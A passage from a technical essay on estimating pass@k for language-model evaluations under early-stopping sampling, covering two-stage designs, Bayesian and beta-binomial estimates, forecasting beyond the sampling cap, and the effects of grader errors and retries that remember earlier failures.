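
#### Logs from model training

Some training methods already collect data this way. One version of *Reinforce-Ada* (2025), a reinforcement learning method for language models, samples responses to a prompt until K of them are correct or it reaches a cap. Its simulations of the sampling required use caps of 32, 64 and 128 responses and draw responses in batches of one-eighth of the cap (four at a time for a cap of 32). The log may therefore contain responses after the K-th correct one. To use the formula with r = K, the evaluator can discard those extra responses, which leaves exactly the log that sampling one at a time would have produced.

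Another version waits for K correct and K incorrect responses, because the training needs examples of both. If responses are sampled one at a time with no cap, the same counting of orders applies. When the last response is the K-th correct one and there are more than K incorrect ones, the estimate of p is (K − 1)/(N − 1), as before. When the last response is the K-th incorrect one and there are more than K correct ones, the evaluator deletes that last response and divides the number of correct responses by N − 1. If there are exactly K of each, either kind could have come last, so the evaluator deletes nothing and the estimate is 1/2.

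### A two-stage design

Deciding after every attempt whether to continue is awkward when attempts run in parallel. It is simpler to make n0 attempts at every problem, then m − n0 more at each problem where all n0 failed. The last section's plan of three attempts, then seven more if all three failed, is an example with n0 = 3 and m = 10.

For k up to n0, the evaluator applies the standard estimator to the first stage alone, because that stage is an ordinary fixed sample. For larger k, a problem scores 1 if the first stage had any success. Otherwise, its score is the standard estimator applied to the second stage, with k − n0 in place of k.

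To see that this is unbiased for k above n0, take the two cases separately. The first stage has a success with probability 1 − q^n0, and the score is then 1. With probability q^n0 it has none, and the second stage makes m − n0 fresh attempts, whose estimate averages 1 − q^(k − n0). The overall average is

(1 − q^n0) + q^n0 × (1 − q^(k − n0)) = 1 − q^k.

At p = 0.2, n0 = 3 and k = 5, this is 0.488 + 0.512 × 0.36 = 0.672, which equals 1 − 0.8^5.

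In pseudocode, with standard(n, c, k) for the standard estimator:

```
sample(problem):
    first = grades of n0 attempts
    second = empty list
    if first has no success:
        second = grades of m - n0 more attempts
    return first, second

estimate(first, second, k):        # k from 1 to m
    if k <= n0:
        return standard(n0, successes in first, k)
    if first has a success:
        return 1
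    return standard(m - n0, successes in second, k - n0)
```

The likely mistake is to divide total successes by total attempts across both stages, which overestimates p. With n0 = 3 and m = 10, the expected value of this estimate is p + q³ × 0.7p, or 0.272 when p = 0.2. The bias arises because a problem gets more attempts if the first stage has no successes, but not if the first stage was lucky.

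#### Choosing the size of the first stage

A larger first stage gives a better pass@1 estimate, since its variance for one problem is pq/n0. It doesn't always cost more. On the mixed benchmark from the earlier sections, with 50 problems at p = 0.5 and 50 at p = 0.05, these are the expected numbers of attempts for m = 10:

| First stage | Expected attempts | Standard deviation of pass@1, in points |
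| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 753 | 3.9 |
| 2 | 661 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 644 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 663 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 701 | 1.7 |

A first stage of one attempt is a poor choice because the model fails half of the easier problems on that attempt, and each of those problems then gets all nine remaining attempts. A first stage of four attempts uses 3% more attempts in total than a first stage of three and gives a noticeably better estimate of pass@1.

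#### More than two batches

The same reasoning works for any number of batches if the evaluator stops sampling a problem after the first batch that contains a success. Suppose the earlier batches contained *a* attempts, all failures, and the last batch had *b* attempts and *c* successes. The score is 0 for *k* up to *a*. For *k* from *a* + 1 to *a* + *b*, it is the standard estimator with *n* = *b*, *c* successes and *k* − *a* in place of *k*. For *k* above *a* + *b*, up to the cap, it is 1 if the last batch had a success.

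This could fix the dataset of harmful answers that Schaeffer and colleagues used, in which each prompt was attempted in batches of 60 until an attempt succeeded. If the log kept every grade in the last batch, the first batch is enough to estimate pass@k for k up to 60. For pass@100, a prompt with a success in the first batch scores 1. A prompt with no success in the first batch and two in the second scores 1 − C(58, 40)/C(60, 40) = 0.893.

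It also covers the rule Yang and colleagues used, with a first batch of three attempts followed by batches of one. Dividing the number of successes in the first batch by three gives an unbiased estimate of p.

Yang and colleagues argue that, for the same total number of attempts, early stopping makes better use of each attempt because it adapts to the question. That isn't true for a set of questions that all have p = 0.1. Their rule makes about nine attempts per question, and its root-mean-square error on a single question is 0.16, compared with 0.10 for nine fixed attempts. Using only the first three attempts gives an error of 0.17, which is no better on a single question. Averaging over many questions shrinks that error toward zero, but it doesn't remove the bias of the original estimate.

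### Comparing the designs

The table compares all the designs on the mixed benchmark, which has 100 problems and true pass@1, pass@5 and pass@10 of 27.5%, 59.7% and 70.0%. The attempts are independent, the grader makes no mistakes, and every design except five fixed attempts has a cap of ten. The two-stage design uses n0 = 3. The values are exact, calculated by adding up all possible results weighted by their probabilities rather than by simulation. The standard deviations are in percentage points and describe repeated runs on the same 100 problems.

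| Design | Expected attempts | SD of pass@1 | SD of pass@5 | SD of pass@10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five fixed attempts | 500 | 1.7 | 3.2 | no estimate |
| Stop at first success | 501 | 3.9 | 3.2 | 3.5 |
| Three, then seven if all failed | 644 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 3.5 |
| Stop at second success | 686 | 2.3 | 2.2 | 3.5 |
| Ten fixed attempts | 1,000 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 3.5 |

The last column is the same for every design with a cap of ten attempts, because pass@10 depends only on whether a problem was solved at all. The best of these designs for pass@10 is therefore the one that uses the fewest attempts.

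For smaller k, the designs differ in both cost and precision. A fairer comparison is how many attempts each would need, by repeating the whole run and averaging, to match the precision of ten fixed attempts. Rounded to the nearest ten:

| Design | To match pass@1 | To match pass@5 | To match pass@10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five fixed attempts | 1,000 | 1,170 | no estimate |
| Stop at first success | 5,010 | 1,170 | 500 |
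| Three, then seven if all failed | 2,150 | 970 | 640 |
| Stop at second success | 2,390 | 740 | 690 |
| Ten fixed attempts | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Stopping at the first success takes five times as many attempts as a fixed sample to estimate pass@1, but half as many to estimate pass@10. For pass@5, stopping at the second success takes the fewest attempts.

#### Why the best design changes with k

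Part of the reason is where the attempts go. Medin and colleagues study imaging with very faint light, where each laser pulse either returns a photon from a spot or doesn't, and ask how to divide a budget of pulses among the spots. To estimate every p as precisely as possible on average, the ideal number of pulses is proportional to the square root of pq, which is largest at p = 0.5. Kazdan and colleagues prove the corresponding result for pass@k. In large samples, the ideal number of attempts at a problem is proportional to

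the square root of p × q^(2k − 1),

which is largest at p = 1/(2k). On the mixed benchmark, the easier half should ideally get 70% of the attempts for pass@1, 15% for pass@5 and under 1% for pass@10.

Stopping at the first success gives the easier half 20% of the attempts, and stopping at the second gives it 29%. These shares are far too low for pass@1 and much closer to the ideal for pass@5. The ideal shares require knowing every p in advance, but for pass@1 they would lower the variance by only 13% compared with equal numbers of attempts, according to the formula of Medin and colleagues.

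For pass@5, stopping at the first success has a nearly ideal split but still does worse than ten fixed attempts, because it discards so much information about the problems it solves.

#### Which design to use

An evaluator who mainly wants pass@1 should use a fixed sample. Reaching a given precision takes the same number of attempts whether n is five or ten, and stopping early only increases that number. An evaluator who wants only pass@m should stop at the first success.

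Stopping at the second success is a good default for estimating the whole curve from 1 to m if attempts run one at a time. On this benchmark, it uses 31% fewer attempts than the fixed sample and is almost as precise from about the middle of the curve upwards. If the harder half of the benchmark were impossible, stopping at the second success would use 699 attempts, and stopping at the first would use 600.

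Batch discounts favour the two-stage design. At the prices from the last section, stopping at the second success costs about $285 when attempts run one at a time. Ten fixed attempts in one batch cost $208, and the two-stage design costs $134 in two batches. If pass@1 matters as well, a first stage of five attempts lowers its standard deviation from 2.2 points to 1.7 and raises the cost of the two-stage design to about $146. But it also raises the standard deviation of pass@5 from 2.6 points to 3.2, because a first stage of five attempts can score pass@5 only as 0 or 1.

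## Likelihood and Bayesian estimates from stopped runs

An unbiased estimator has to be right on average over repeated runs, so each stopping rule so far has needed its own formula. Likelihood methods instead calculate how probable the recorded log would be under each value of p. The stopping rule doesn't affect how these probabilities compare, but the evaluator has to assume something about how difficulty varies between problems.

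### One log, two plans

Suppose the grades on a problem are wrong, wrong, correct, where each attempt is correct with probability p and wrong with probability q = 1 − p. If the evaluator planned exactly three attempts, the one success could have come in any of three positions, so the probability of one success is 3pq². If the evaluator planned to stop at the first success, a run of three attempts must have its success last, so the probability of such a run is pq². The first probability is three times the second for every p.

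The likelihood is this probability treated as a function of p, and only its relative size at different values of p matters. So the two plans have the same likelihood. In general it is

p^S × q^(N − S),

multiplied by a count of possible orders that doesn't contain p. A problem that reaches the cap unsolved fits the same formula, with S = 0 and N = m.

A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, a probability distribution for p before any attempts. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood and rescaling gives the posterior, the distribution for p after the attempts. If the prior is uniform between 0 and 1, the posterior mean is (S + 1)/(N + 2), which is 2/5 for the three grades above under either plan.

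The average of this estimate over repeated runs does depend on the sampling plan. Suppose p = 0.2 and each run has at most two attempts. If both attempts are always made, the posterior mean is 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4 for zero, one or two successes, and it averages 0.350. If sampling stops at the first success, the posterior mean is 2/3 for a success on attempt 1, 1/2 for a success on attempt 2 and 1/4 for no success, and it averages 0.373. Both averages are well above 0.2 because the uniform prior pulls low estimates up.

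The Bayesian guarantee concerns a different average. Suppose p really is uniform across problems. Then a stopped run succeeds on attempt 1 with probability 1/2, on attempt 2 with probability 1/6 and not at all with probability 1/3. The posterior mean averages

1/2 × 2/3 + 1/6 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1/4 = 1/2,

which is the true average of p. Two fixed attempts also give 1/2. A posterior mean is right on average over the prior, whatever the stopping rule. An unbiased estimator is right on average at every single p, but only under the rule it was built for.

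### The argument over the stopping rule

The usual example comes from *Inference for a Bernoulli process (a Bayesian view)*, by Lindley and Phillips (1976). The online textbook chapter *The likelihood principle* works through it. Someone flips a coin, gets 9 heads and 3 tails, and wants to know whether the coin favours heads. A standard significance test calculates the probability that a fair coin would give a result at least this favourable to heads.

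If the plan was to flip 12 times, the p-value for 9 heads and 3 tails is the chance that a fair coin gives 9 or more heads, which is 299/4,096 = 0.073. If the plan was to flip until the third tail, a result at least this good means at most two tails in the first 11 flips, which has probability 67/2,048 = 0.033. At the usual 5% threshold, the flips count as evidence against a fair coin only under the second plan. A Bayesian with a given prior gets the same posterior under both plans, because both likelihoods are proportional to p⁹q³.

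The Bayesian view, known as the stopping rule principle, dates from the 1940s. James Berger and Robert Wolpert defended it in a 1988 monograph. *Stopping rules and the likelihood function* (Lindsey, 1997) quotes their statement that the reason for stopping "should be irrelevant to evidentiary conclusions" about the unknown quantity. Their best argument is that if an experimenter dies without recording the stopping rule, an analyst shouldn't have to guess it before using the data. Lindsey answers that the experimenter's prior may be missing too.

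The strongest objection is that a stopping rule can be used to cheat. In a discussion printed in *The Foundations of Statistical Inference* (1962), the statistician Peter Armitage considered someone who samples until the data are far enough from a hypothesis. He said that a reader who doesn't know this will be misled.

Leonard Savage replied that there is a limit to how often this can work. Take an urn with either three red balls and one black or three black and one red. Each red draw multiplies the odds in favour of the red urn by 3, and each black draw divides them by 3. A cheat who starts from even odds and wants them above 10 has to keep drawing until the reds lead by three. If the urn is mostly black, the chance that this ever happens is 1/27. In general, the chance of reaching odds above 10 in favour of a false hypothesis is at most 1/10, whatever the stopping rule.

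The same limit applies to an early-stopped run. If the true p is 0.1, the most misleading evidence for p = 0.5 is a success on attempt 1, which is 5 times as likely under p = 0.5 as under p = 0.1. This happens 10% of the time, below the 20% limit for a factor of 5.

Savage conceded that if the truth is only slightly on the wrong side of zero, a persistent experimenter is almost sure to mislead, but he replied that the prior had treated values so close to zero as improbable. David Cox thought that this changed the question, because asking whether data are consistent with one hypothesis needn't involve a prior over the others. George Barnard, who had proposed the principle in 1947 and later introduced Savage to it, had come to think that the stopping rule was irrelevant when choosing among specified alternatives but relevant when testing a single hypothesis with no alternatives specified. The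 dispute has continued. In *A Frequentist Solution to Lindley & Phillips' Stopping Rule Problem*, Kubiak (2014) uses the sex ratio of koalas to argue that the subject under study can show which rule and model suit the test.

Estimating pass@k means choosing among specified alternatives, the values of p from 0 to 1, so even Barnard's narrower version lets the evaluator ignore the stopping rule. But a benchmark score combines hundreds of estimates, and people compare it with other scores. If every estimate errs in the same direction, the errors add up and the long-run average matters in practice. In the same discussion, Maurice Bartlett called unbiased estimates unimportant, but noted that for six successes in 100 attempts, the unbiased estimate is 6/100 if the sample size was fixed and 5/99 (Haldane's formula) if the run stopped at the sixth success.

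Both sides need the stopping rule to depend only on logged results. In Lindsey's counterexample, the log shows one success and two failures, but the experimenter also looked at a fourth trial and would have reported it only if it was a success. The likelihood pq² is therefore wrong, because it leaves out the fourth trial, which failed. An evaluator who drops a failed last attempt because it "timed out" makes the same error.

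### One solved problem under two priors

A stopped run gives at most one success per problem, so the prior matters a great deal. A convenient family of priors is the beta distribution, written Beta(α, β), whose density is proportional to p^(α − 1) × q^(β − 1) and whose mean is α/(α + β). Beta(1, 1) is the uniform distribution. After N attempts with S successes, the posterior is Beta(α + S, β + N − S), and the expected pass@k is

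With a Beta(α, β) prior on a problem's success rate and S correct answers in N samples, the posterior mean of pass@k is 1 − the product of (β + N − S + j)/(α + β + N + j) for j from 0 to k − 1.

*When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026) uses this formula to predict success over many attempts from a few short ones.

Suppose the model solves a problem on attempt 1 and the run stops. Here are two priors with the same mean, 0.1:

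| Prior | Estimate of p | Estimate of pass@10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Beta(1, 9) | 0.182 | 0.763 |
| Beta(0.1, 0.9) | 0.550 | 0.933 |

Under Beta(1, 9) nearly all problems are fairly hard, so one success is mostly luck. Under Beta(0.1, 0.9) about half the problems have p below 0.001 and a few are almost certain to be solved, so one success suggests an easy problem. The estimate of p under Beta(1, 9) is a third of the estimate under Beta(0.1, 0.9), although the data and the average difficulty are the same. With 50 successes in 100 attempts, the two estimates would be 0.464 and 0.496.

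Both priors predict that 10% of first attempts succeed, so only attempts that follow failures can help an evaluator choose between them. Among problems whose first nine attempts fail, the tenth succeeds 5.3% of the time under Beta(1, 9) and 1% under Beta(0.1, 0.9). An evaluator can therefore estimate the prior from the results of a whole benchmark.

### Fitting the spread of difficulty

The beta-binomial model does this. It assumes that each problem's p comes from one beta distribution and chooses the α and β that make the observed counts most probable. For c successes in n fixed attempts, the probability averaged over p is

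C(n, c) × B(α + c, β + n − c) / B(α, β),

where B is the beta function, the constant that makes a beta density add up to 1. The fit multiplies these probabilities over all problems and searches for the highest product.

If sampling on each problem instead stops at the r-th success, the matching model is beta-negative-binomial. Its probability has the same two beta functions, with N and r in place of n and c, but the number of possible orders is C(N − 1, r − 1) instead of C(N, r). Neither count contains α or β, so neither affects which values of α and β maximize the likelihood. *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* omits the count when fitting 57 problems.

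For the log wrong, wrong, correct, a uniform distribution of p gives a likelihood of 3 × B(2, 3) = 3/12 under the fixed plan and 1/12 under the stopped one. The ratio is 3 for every α and β, so entering N and S as n and c is correct here, although it gave wrong results in the standard estimator. The beta-negative-binomial model that Schaeffer and colleagues suggested for their stopped dataset would give the same α and β as the ordinary beta-binomial. The cap needs no correction either, as long as every unsolved problem stays in the data with S = 0 and N = m.

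#### Ratios lose the protection

Fitting a beta distribution to the ratios S/N gives poor estimates, because the ratios are biased and much too spread out. Suppose every problem has p = 0.1 and the cap is ten. The ratios have a mean of 0.235 and a standard deviation of 0.30, even though the problems don't differ. The beta distribution with that mean and standard deviation is roughly Beta(0.25, 0.81). It gives a pass@10 of 0.53 and a pass@100 of 0.73, while the true values are 0.65 and almost exactly 1. On a large benchmark, a beta-binomial fit to the same log would be tightly concentrated around 0.1 and would estimate both values correctly.

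#### A uniform prior is not neutral

Fitting the prior takes more work than assuming a uniform one, the default in *Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025, presented at ICLR 2026). *Don't Pass@k* proposes replacing pass@k with posterior estimates of the success rate. It proves that with a uniform prior and the same number of attempts at every question, ranking models by posterior mean gives the same order as ranking them by average accuracy.

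With early stopping the number of attempts varies, and the equivalence breaks. Consider again model A, with p = 0.35 on every problem, and model B, with p = 0.8 on half and 0 on the rest. These are the expected estimates of pass@1 on a large benchmark, with ten attempts or a cap of ten:

| Method | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True pass@1 | 0.350 | 0.400 |
| Uniform prior, ten fixed attempts | 0.375 | 0.417 |
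| Uniform prior, stopped at first success | 0.480 | 0.356 |
| Fitted beta, stopped at first success | 0.350 | 0.403 |

The uniform prior ranks the wrong model ahead by 12 points, about the same margin as averaging S/N gives. The stopping rule correctly has no effect on each posterior, but the prior fits neither model. The fitted beta ranks the models correctly because B's later attempts hardly ever succeed, a pattern that requires a distribution with most of its weight near 0 and 1.

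A fitted distribution also provides error bars. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), which warns against normal-approximation intervals on small benchmarks, recommends a hierarchical Bayesian model for pass@k. Such a model jointly estimates each problem's p and the distribution those values come from. The paper finds it unclear how best to build a corresponding interval without a hierarchical model. The model's error bars cover the uncertainty about α and β, but they assume that p follows a beta distribution across problems.

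### Forecasting far beyond the budget

When k is within the cap, counting solved problems already gives an unbiased estimate of pass@k. A fitted distribution can also estimate pass@k at much larger k, which counting can't do. Kazdan and colleagues built their forecasting method to predict pass@k when k is far above the number of attempts per problem.

Kazdan and colleagues' sampling rule picks the problem with the fewest successes and breaks ties by fewest attempts, so a solved problem never gets another attempt while any problem is unsolved. If even one problem is still unsolved when the budget runs out, sampling stopped at the first success for every solved problem, and the attempts were made in the same rounds as in Reset-and-Discard. In that case, they fit a beta-binomial model to a stopped log. They show that this is legitimate because the rule depends only on earlier results and so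 multiplies the likelihood by a factor that does not contain α or β.

#### The test and its results

They tested the method on saved attempts from two earlier studies. The problems came from Code Contests (competitive programming), MATH (competition mathematics) and AdvBench (harmful requests), with three to six models on each. They treated pass@k computed from all 10,000 attempts at each problem as the true value. The AdvBench attempts seem to come from the same source as the stopped dataset of Schaeffer and colleagues, so the true values for AdvBench may not be based on a clean, fixed-size sample.

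The stated budgets range from 10 to 1,000 total attempts, but the main comparison uses 10,000, or about 78 for each of 128 problems. The paper compares its forecasts for k from 10 to 1,000 with two older methods. One fits a straight line to pass@k on logarithmic axes. The other sorts observed success ratios into bins and fits a beta distribution to the bins.

The new method's estimates were the most accurate across the models and datasets. For some models, its mean squared error was less than a tenth of the others'. The straight line often predicted success rates above 100%, and the binned fit was too low at large k. The straight line also wrongly treats estimates of pass@k at different k as independent and equally noisy, even though they come from the same attempts.

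In this comparison, the older methods got the same number of attempts at every problem, while the new one had both the adaptive rule and the better fit. Kazdan and colleagues acknowledge that on their datasets it is "difficult to empirically isolate the benefits of the sampling method alone". The results are therefore good evidence for the combined method and for not fitting ratios, but weak evidence for the sampling rule itself.

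The support for the adaptive rule comes from simulations. In one, half of 100 problems have p = 0.3 and half are impossible, so pass@1,000 is almost exactly 0.5. When every problem gets the same number of attempts, the fit can't separate impossible problems from hard ones, and its forecast is too high. The adaptive rule's forecast gets close to 0.5 quickly. The rule also does well when a few very hard problems sit among many easy ones. When most problems are hard, the two ways of sampling are nearly the same, so the adaptive rule no longer helps.

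#### What the beta shape decides

Kazdan and colleagues prove that the forecast converges as the budget grows, provided that every p lies strictly between 0 and 1. Their own example, in which half the problems are impossible, doesn't meet this condition. They also note that the forecast may converge to the wrong value, because the difficulties of real problems needn't follow a beta distribution.

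On the mixed benchmark, where half the problems have p = 0.5 and half have p = 0.05, the true pass@10 is 0.700. With unlimited attempts at every problem, the beta fit converges to about Beta(0.86, 2.37) and gives 0.763. With early stopping and a cap of ten attempts, the fit on a very large benchmark converges to about Beta(0.53, 1.35) and gives 0.702. The two sampling plans therefore lead to the same answer in the long run only if the beta shape is right. When it is wrong, the stopped fit still follows the solved-by-attempt curve closely, because a stopped run records only the data in that curve.

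Past the cap there is nothing to follow. Here are three ways the difficulties could be distributed:

| Distribution of p | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Half at 0.5, half at 0.05 | 27.5% | 59.7% | 70.0% | 99.7% |
| Beta(0.53, 1.35) | 28.3% | 59.1% | 70.2% | 90.8% |
| 45% at 0.53, 33% at 0.12, 22% impossible | 27.8% | 59.6% | 68.8% | 78.0% |

These three curves stay within 1.5 percentage points of each other through the tenth attempt. With 100 problems drawn at random, the noise at each attempt is three to five points, so no method could use a stopped log with a cap of ten to tell the curves apart. At k = 100, they differ by up to 22 points. An evaluator who fits a beta distribution would report about 91% in all three cases, with error bars that leave out most of this uncertainty.

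Ten fixed attempts per problem would help a little, since they would show how many problems the model solves repeatedly. But they would add little information about the hard problems, which determine pass@100. More attempts at the unsolved problems would help much more. After 50 attempts per problem, the model would have solved about 96% of the problems in the first case and 78% in the third.

Impossible problems cause the most difficulty, because a beta distribution cannot assign a fixed share of problems a success rate of exactly zero. *Estimating Pass@k from Fewer Samples with Hierarchical Bayesian Priors* (Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues, ICML, 2026) compares several fitted priors for small budgets, including one that adds such a share, which is called zero inflation. The paper finds three regimes across Code Contests and HumanEval, both mentioned above, and a third set of programming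 problems. Zero inflation was particularly informative in the regime where many problems had success rates near zero. The paper also offers a diagnostic for whether more sampling is likely to help, and ties its interpretation to the fitted prior.

The good results of Kazdan and colleagues suggest that the distribution of difficulty across real problems is often close enough to a beta distribution for forecasts up to k = 1,000. They caution that developers need forecasts at k several orders of magnitude higher, and that 10,000 attempts per problem can't measure success rates below about 1 in 10,000. I would treat a forecast at ten times the cap as a reasonable guess and fit at least one other distribution to see how much the forecast changes.

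### Stopping when the estimate is precise

If the posterior doesn't depend on the stopping rule, an evaluator can also stop when the posterior is narrow enough. Hariri and colleagues recommend adding attempts until the credible interval, a range that contains the true value with a stated posterior probability, narrows to a chosen width.

Their evidence for the efficiency of posterior means comes from 11 models with 80 attempts per question. They counted how many attempts per question the ranking of the models needed to settle into its final order. On the HMMT'25 mathematics contest, this took 44.2 attempts on average with posterior means and 69.5 with pass@k. On BrUMO'25, it took 27.1 and 48.5, respectively. But the final order was a ranking by average accuracy. Pass@8 can rank models differently however many attempts it gets, so part of the gap exists because pass@k and average accuracy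 measure different things.

The UK AI Security Institute's optstop, the software behind *Knowing When to Stop* (August 2026), fits a hierarchical model as results come in. It stops sampling for a question, or for a whole model and task, when the 97% credible interval is narrower than a threshold. The tests used a threshold of 0.05, or 2.5 percentage points either way. A second rule stops sampling when more data no longer narrow the interval. The justification is the stopping rule principle.

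In the nine test settings, with about 200 questions and ten planned attempts at each, the rule would have skipped between 57.2% and 97.3% of attempts, 81.1% on average. In the three settings where answers were graded correct or incorrect, it would have skipped 59% to 84%. Stopping barely changed the scores, with an estimated effect of +0.0003 pooled over all nine settings (97% interval −0.002 to +0.003).

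The pooled figure is limited evidence about pass/fail grading, because six of the nine settings used graded scores and two of the three pass/fail settings were inconclusive on their own. In separate simulations, intervals meant to contain the true value 94% of the time did so about 80% of the time, which the paper attributes to small samples. A valid posterior doesn't guarantee how often its intervals will contain the true value when that value is fixed.

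These savings can't be compared with those from stopping at the first success, because optstop estimates the average success rate, and a precise estimate of that rate can still allow a wide range of pass@k values. An interval for p from 0 to 0.05 meets the threshold, but for a single problem it allows a pass@100 anywhere from 0 to 0.994. As a safeguard, when the estimated rate is below 1%, the software multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the threshold, so the interval has to be narrower than 0.01. Even then, p between 0 and 0.01 allows a pass@100 of up to 0.634. An evaluator who wants pass@100 should apply the width rule to the interval for pass@100.

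## When grading errors, memory between attempts or parallel runs break the method

The estimators so far require a grader that makes no mistakes, independent attempts with a constant p, and attempts that run to the end. Real evaluations often break at least one of these conditions. The log then usually still gives a correct estimate of some quantity, but that quantity may not be pass@k.

### False acceptances end runs too soon

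Suppose 2% of attempts at a problem are correct and the grader accepts all of them, but it also accepts another 2% that are wrong. With a cap of 50 attempts, stopping at the first accepted answer gives an expected solve rate of 1 − 0.96^50 = 0.870. Half of the accepted answers are wrong, so an audit that removes them lowers the score to 0.435. The true pass@50 is 1 − 0.98^50 = 0.636. The audited score is 0.201 too low because some runs stopped at a wrong answer when they would have found a correct one within the cap.

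Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the general formula. Write a for the chance that an attempt is right and accepted, and s for the chance that the grader accepts it at all. The chance of ending up with a right answer after at most N attempts is

(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

The bracket is the chance that the grader accepts something, and a/s is the share of accepted answers that are right. With a = 0.02 and s = 0.04:

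| Cap | Reported | After the audit | True pass@k at the cap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.040 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 10 | 0.335 | 0.168 | 0.183 |
| 50 | 0.870 | 0.435 | 0.636 |
| 200 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.982 |

Running all 50 attempts with this grader would also give the reported 0.870, so stopping early adds no error to that figure. The audited 0.435 is the right number for a product that gives its user the first accepted answer. If the grader never rejects a right answer, the true pass@50 must lie between these two numbers.

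A statistical correction can't close that gap. One method treats each false acceptance as a failed attempt after which the problem reached its cap, and applies the Kaplan-Meier estimate, but this gives the right answer only for some benchmarks. In the example it gives the correct value, 0.636. In another benchmark, half the problems have p = 0.04 and attract no false acceptances, while the other half are impossible and the grader wrongly accepts 4% of attempts. On average, its audited log has the same number of right and wrong acceptances at every attempt as the example's, so the estimate is again 0.636. This is higher than the true pass@50 of 0.435 because the false acceptances only ended runs that could not have succeeded.

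When the grader accepts a wrong answer, the evaluator has to resume sampling that problem from the next attempt, up to the cap. In the original example, this takes an average of 31.8 attempts per problem, compared with 21.8 when the evaluator trusts the grader and 50 for a fixed-sample run. Someone also has to check about 1.3 accepted answers per problem.

### How often graders are wrong

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan pointed out in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) that more attempts cannot raise the accuracy of accepted answers above a ceiling, which is a/s in the formula. They graded HumanEval answers with the original tests, then rechecked them with a much larger set of tests. When accepting a wrong answer carried a penalty, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if computing was free.

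Later acceptances are less reliable because most of the remaining problems are hard. Suppose the grader also wrongly accepts 2% of all attempts on each problem in the mixed benchmark from earlier sections, where half the problems have p = 0.5 and half have p = 0.05. Then 7% of acceptances on the first attempt are false, compared with 28% on the tenth. If a false acceptance does four times as much harm as a right answer does good, the tenth attempt does more harm than good on average. An audit that samples only first-attempt acceptances will also underestimate how often the grader's acceptances are false overall.

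Recent studies have measured grading error rates well above zero. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software issues, each with tests taken from the developers' own fix. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) ran all the developers' tests on accepted patches from three tools, instead of only the test files that the fix had changed, and 7.8% of the patches failed. This is more likely an underestimate, since the developers' tests miss errors too. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) used a model to write new tests aimed at plausible but wrong patches. The new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 accepted patches from the top 30 agents, or 19.8%, and the leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. However, the model-written tests may also reject some good patches.

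*Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) audited the official graders of six benchmarks and found more leniency than strictness. On DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, it removed one block of changes at a time from reference solutions. For 36 of 106 tasks, at least one of these incomplete solutions still got full marks.

Another of the six, MCP-Atlas, uses a language model as its judge. When Zhang and colleagues gave the judge the same input twice, its verdict differed on 72 of 500 tasks. This instability is especially bad when a run stops at the first accepted answer. If the judge accepts a particular wrong answer 5% of the time, a model that repeats that answer 50 times has a 92% chance of being marked correct.

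*KernelAudit* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) checked six graders of AI-written GPU code. Among the accepted programs that the audit could label, between 51.7% and 66.9% failed. These rates don't carry over to a model's normal output, because the pool of 716 programs included deliberately constructed test cases.

The error rate also depends on the model. On HumanEval, Iyengar found that the original tests accept 1.5% of the wrong answers from Vicuna-7B and 31% of those from GPT-4o, a much stronger model. Stroebl and colleagues found that weaker models' accepted answers are wrong more often. Both findings can hold because weaker models give more wrong answers. If the stronger model were right 90% of the time and the weaker one 10%, false acceptances would make up about 3% of the stronger model's accepted answers and 12% of the weaker one's. In a comparison with a high cap, more of the weaker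 model's score may therefore come from false acceptances.

#### False rejections

A grader that rejects correct answers lowers the measured p. If it accepts a share τ of them and never accepts a wrong one, the measured pass@m is 1 − (1 − τp)^m. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) found that test suites written by language models accepted only 4% to 44% of correct solutions. With p = 0.2 and τ = 0.1, pass@10 would appear as 0.183 instead of 0.893.

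Stroebl and colleagues consider false rejections less of a problem, because the model can keep trying until the grader accepts a correct answer. That works if the grader's mistakes vary from attempt to attempt. If a test requires a specific error message that the task never mentions, every further attempt may be rejected, and sampling then continues until it reaches the cap.

Audits often miss correct attempts that were graded as failures. *SWE-Proof* (2026), a benchmark that asks models to fix software issues with machine-checked proofs, audits only submissions that have already passed and can only lower their grades. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) audited 150 recorded failures. The agent had succeeded in 10.7% of them, and the task itself was broken in another 4.7%. An early-stopped log contains many more rejected attempts than accepted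 ones, so auditing the rejected ones takes more work.

### Retries that remember earlier failures

When an agent fails, it often tries again in the same conversation, with the failed attempt still in view. The retry isn't an independent attempt. Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, models the case where old failures get in the way. The initial attempt succeeds with probability p0, and every retry after a failure succeeds with a lower probability p1. To miss in K tries, the agent has to fail once at the original rate and K − 1 times at the lower one, so the chance of success within K tries is

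p0 + (1 − p0) × (1 − (1 − p1)^(K − 1)).

For p0 = 0.3, p1 = 0.1 and five attempts, the probability of at least one success is 0.3 + 0.7 × (1 − 0.9^4) = 0.54. Five independent attempts at p = 0.3 would give 1 − 0.7^5 = 0.83.

The solved-by-attempt curve still measures how many problems this agent solves within a given number of tries, and its first point is still an unbiased estimate of pass@1. But the later points no longer estimate pass@k, and the formulas for stopping at the r-th success fail because they require every ordering of the same number of successes and failures to be equally likely.

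Feedback can also help, since a compiler error might show the model which line to fix. With p0 = 0.3 and p1 = 0.5, the probability of at least one correct answer in five tries is 0.96, compared with 0.83 for independent attempts.

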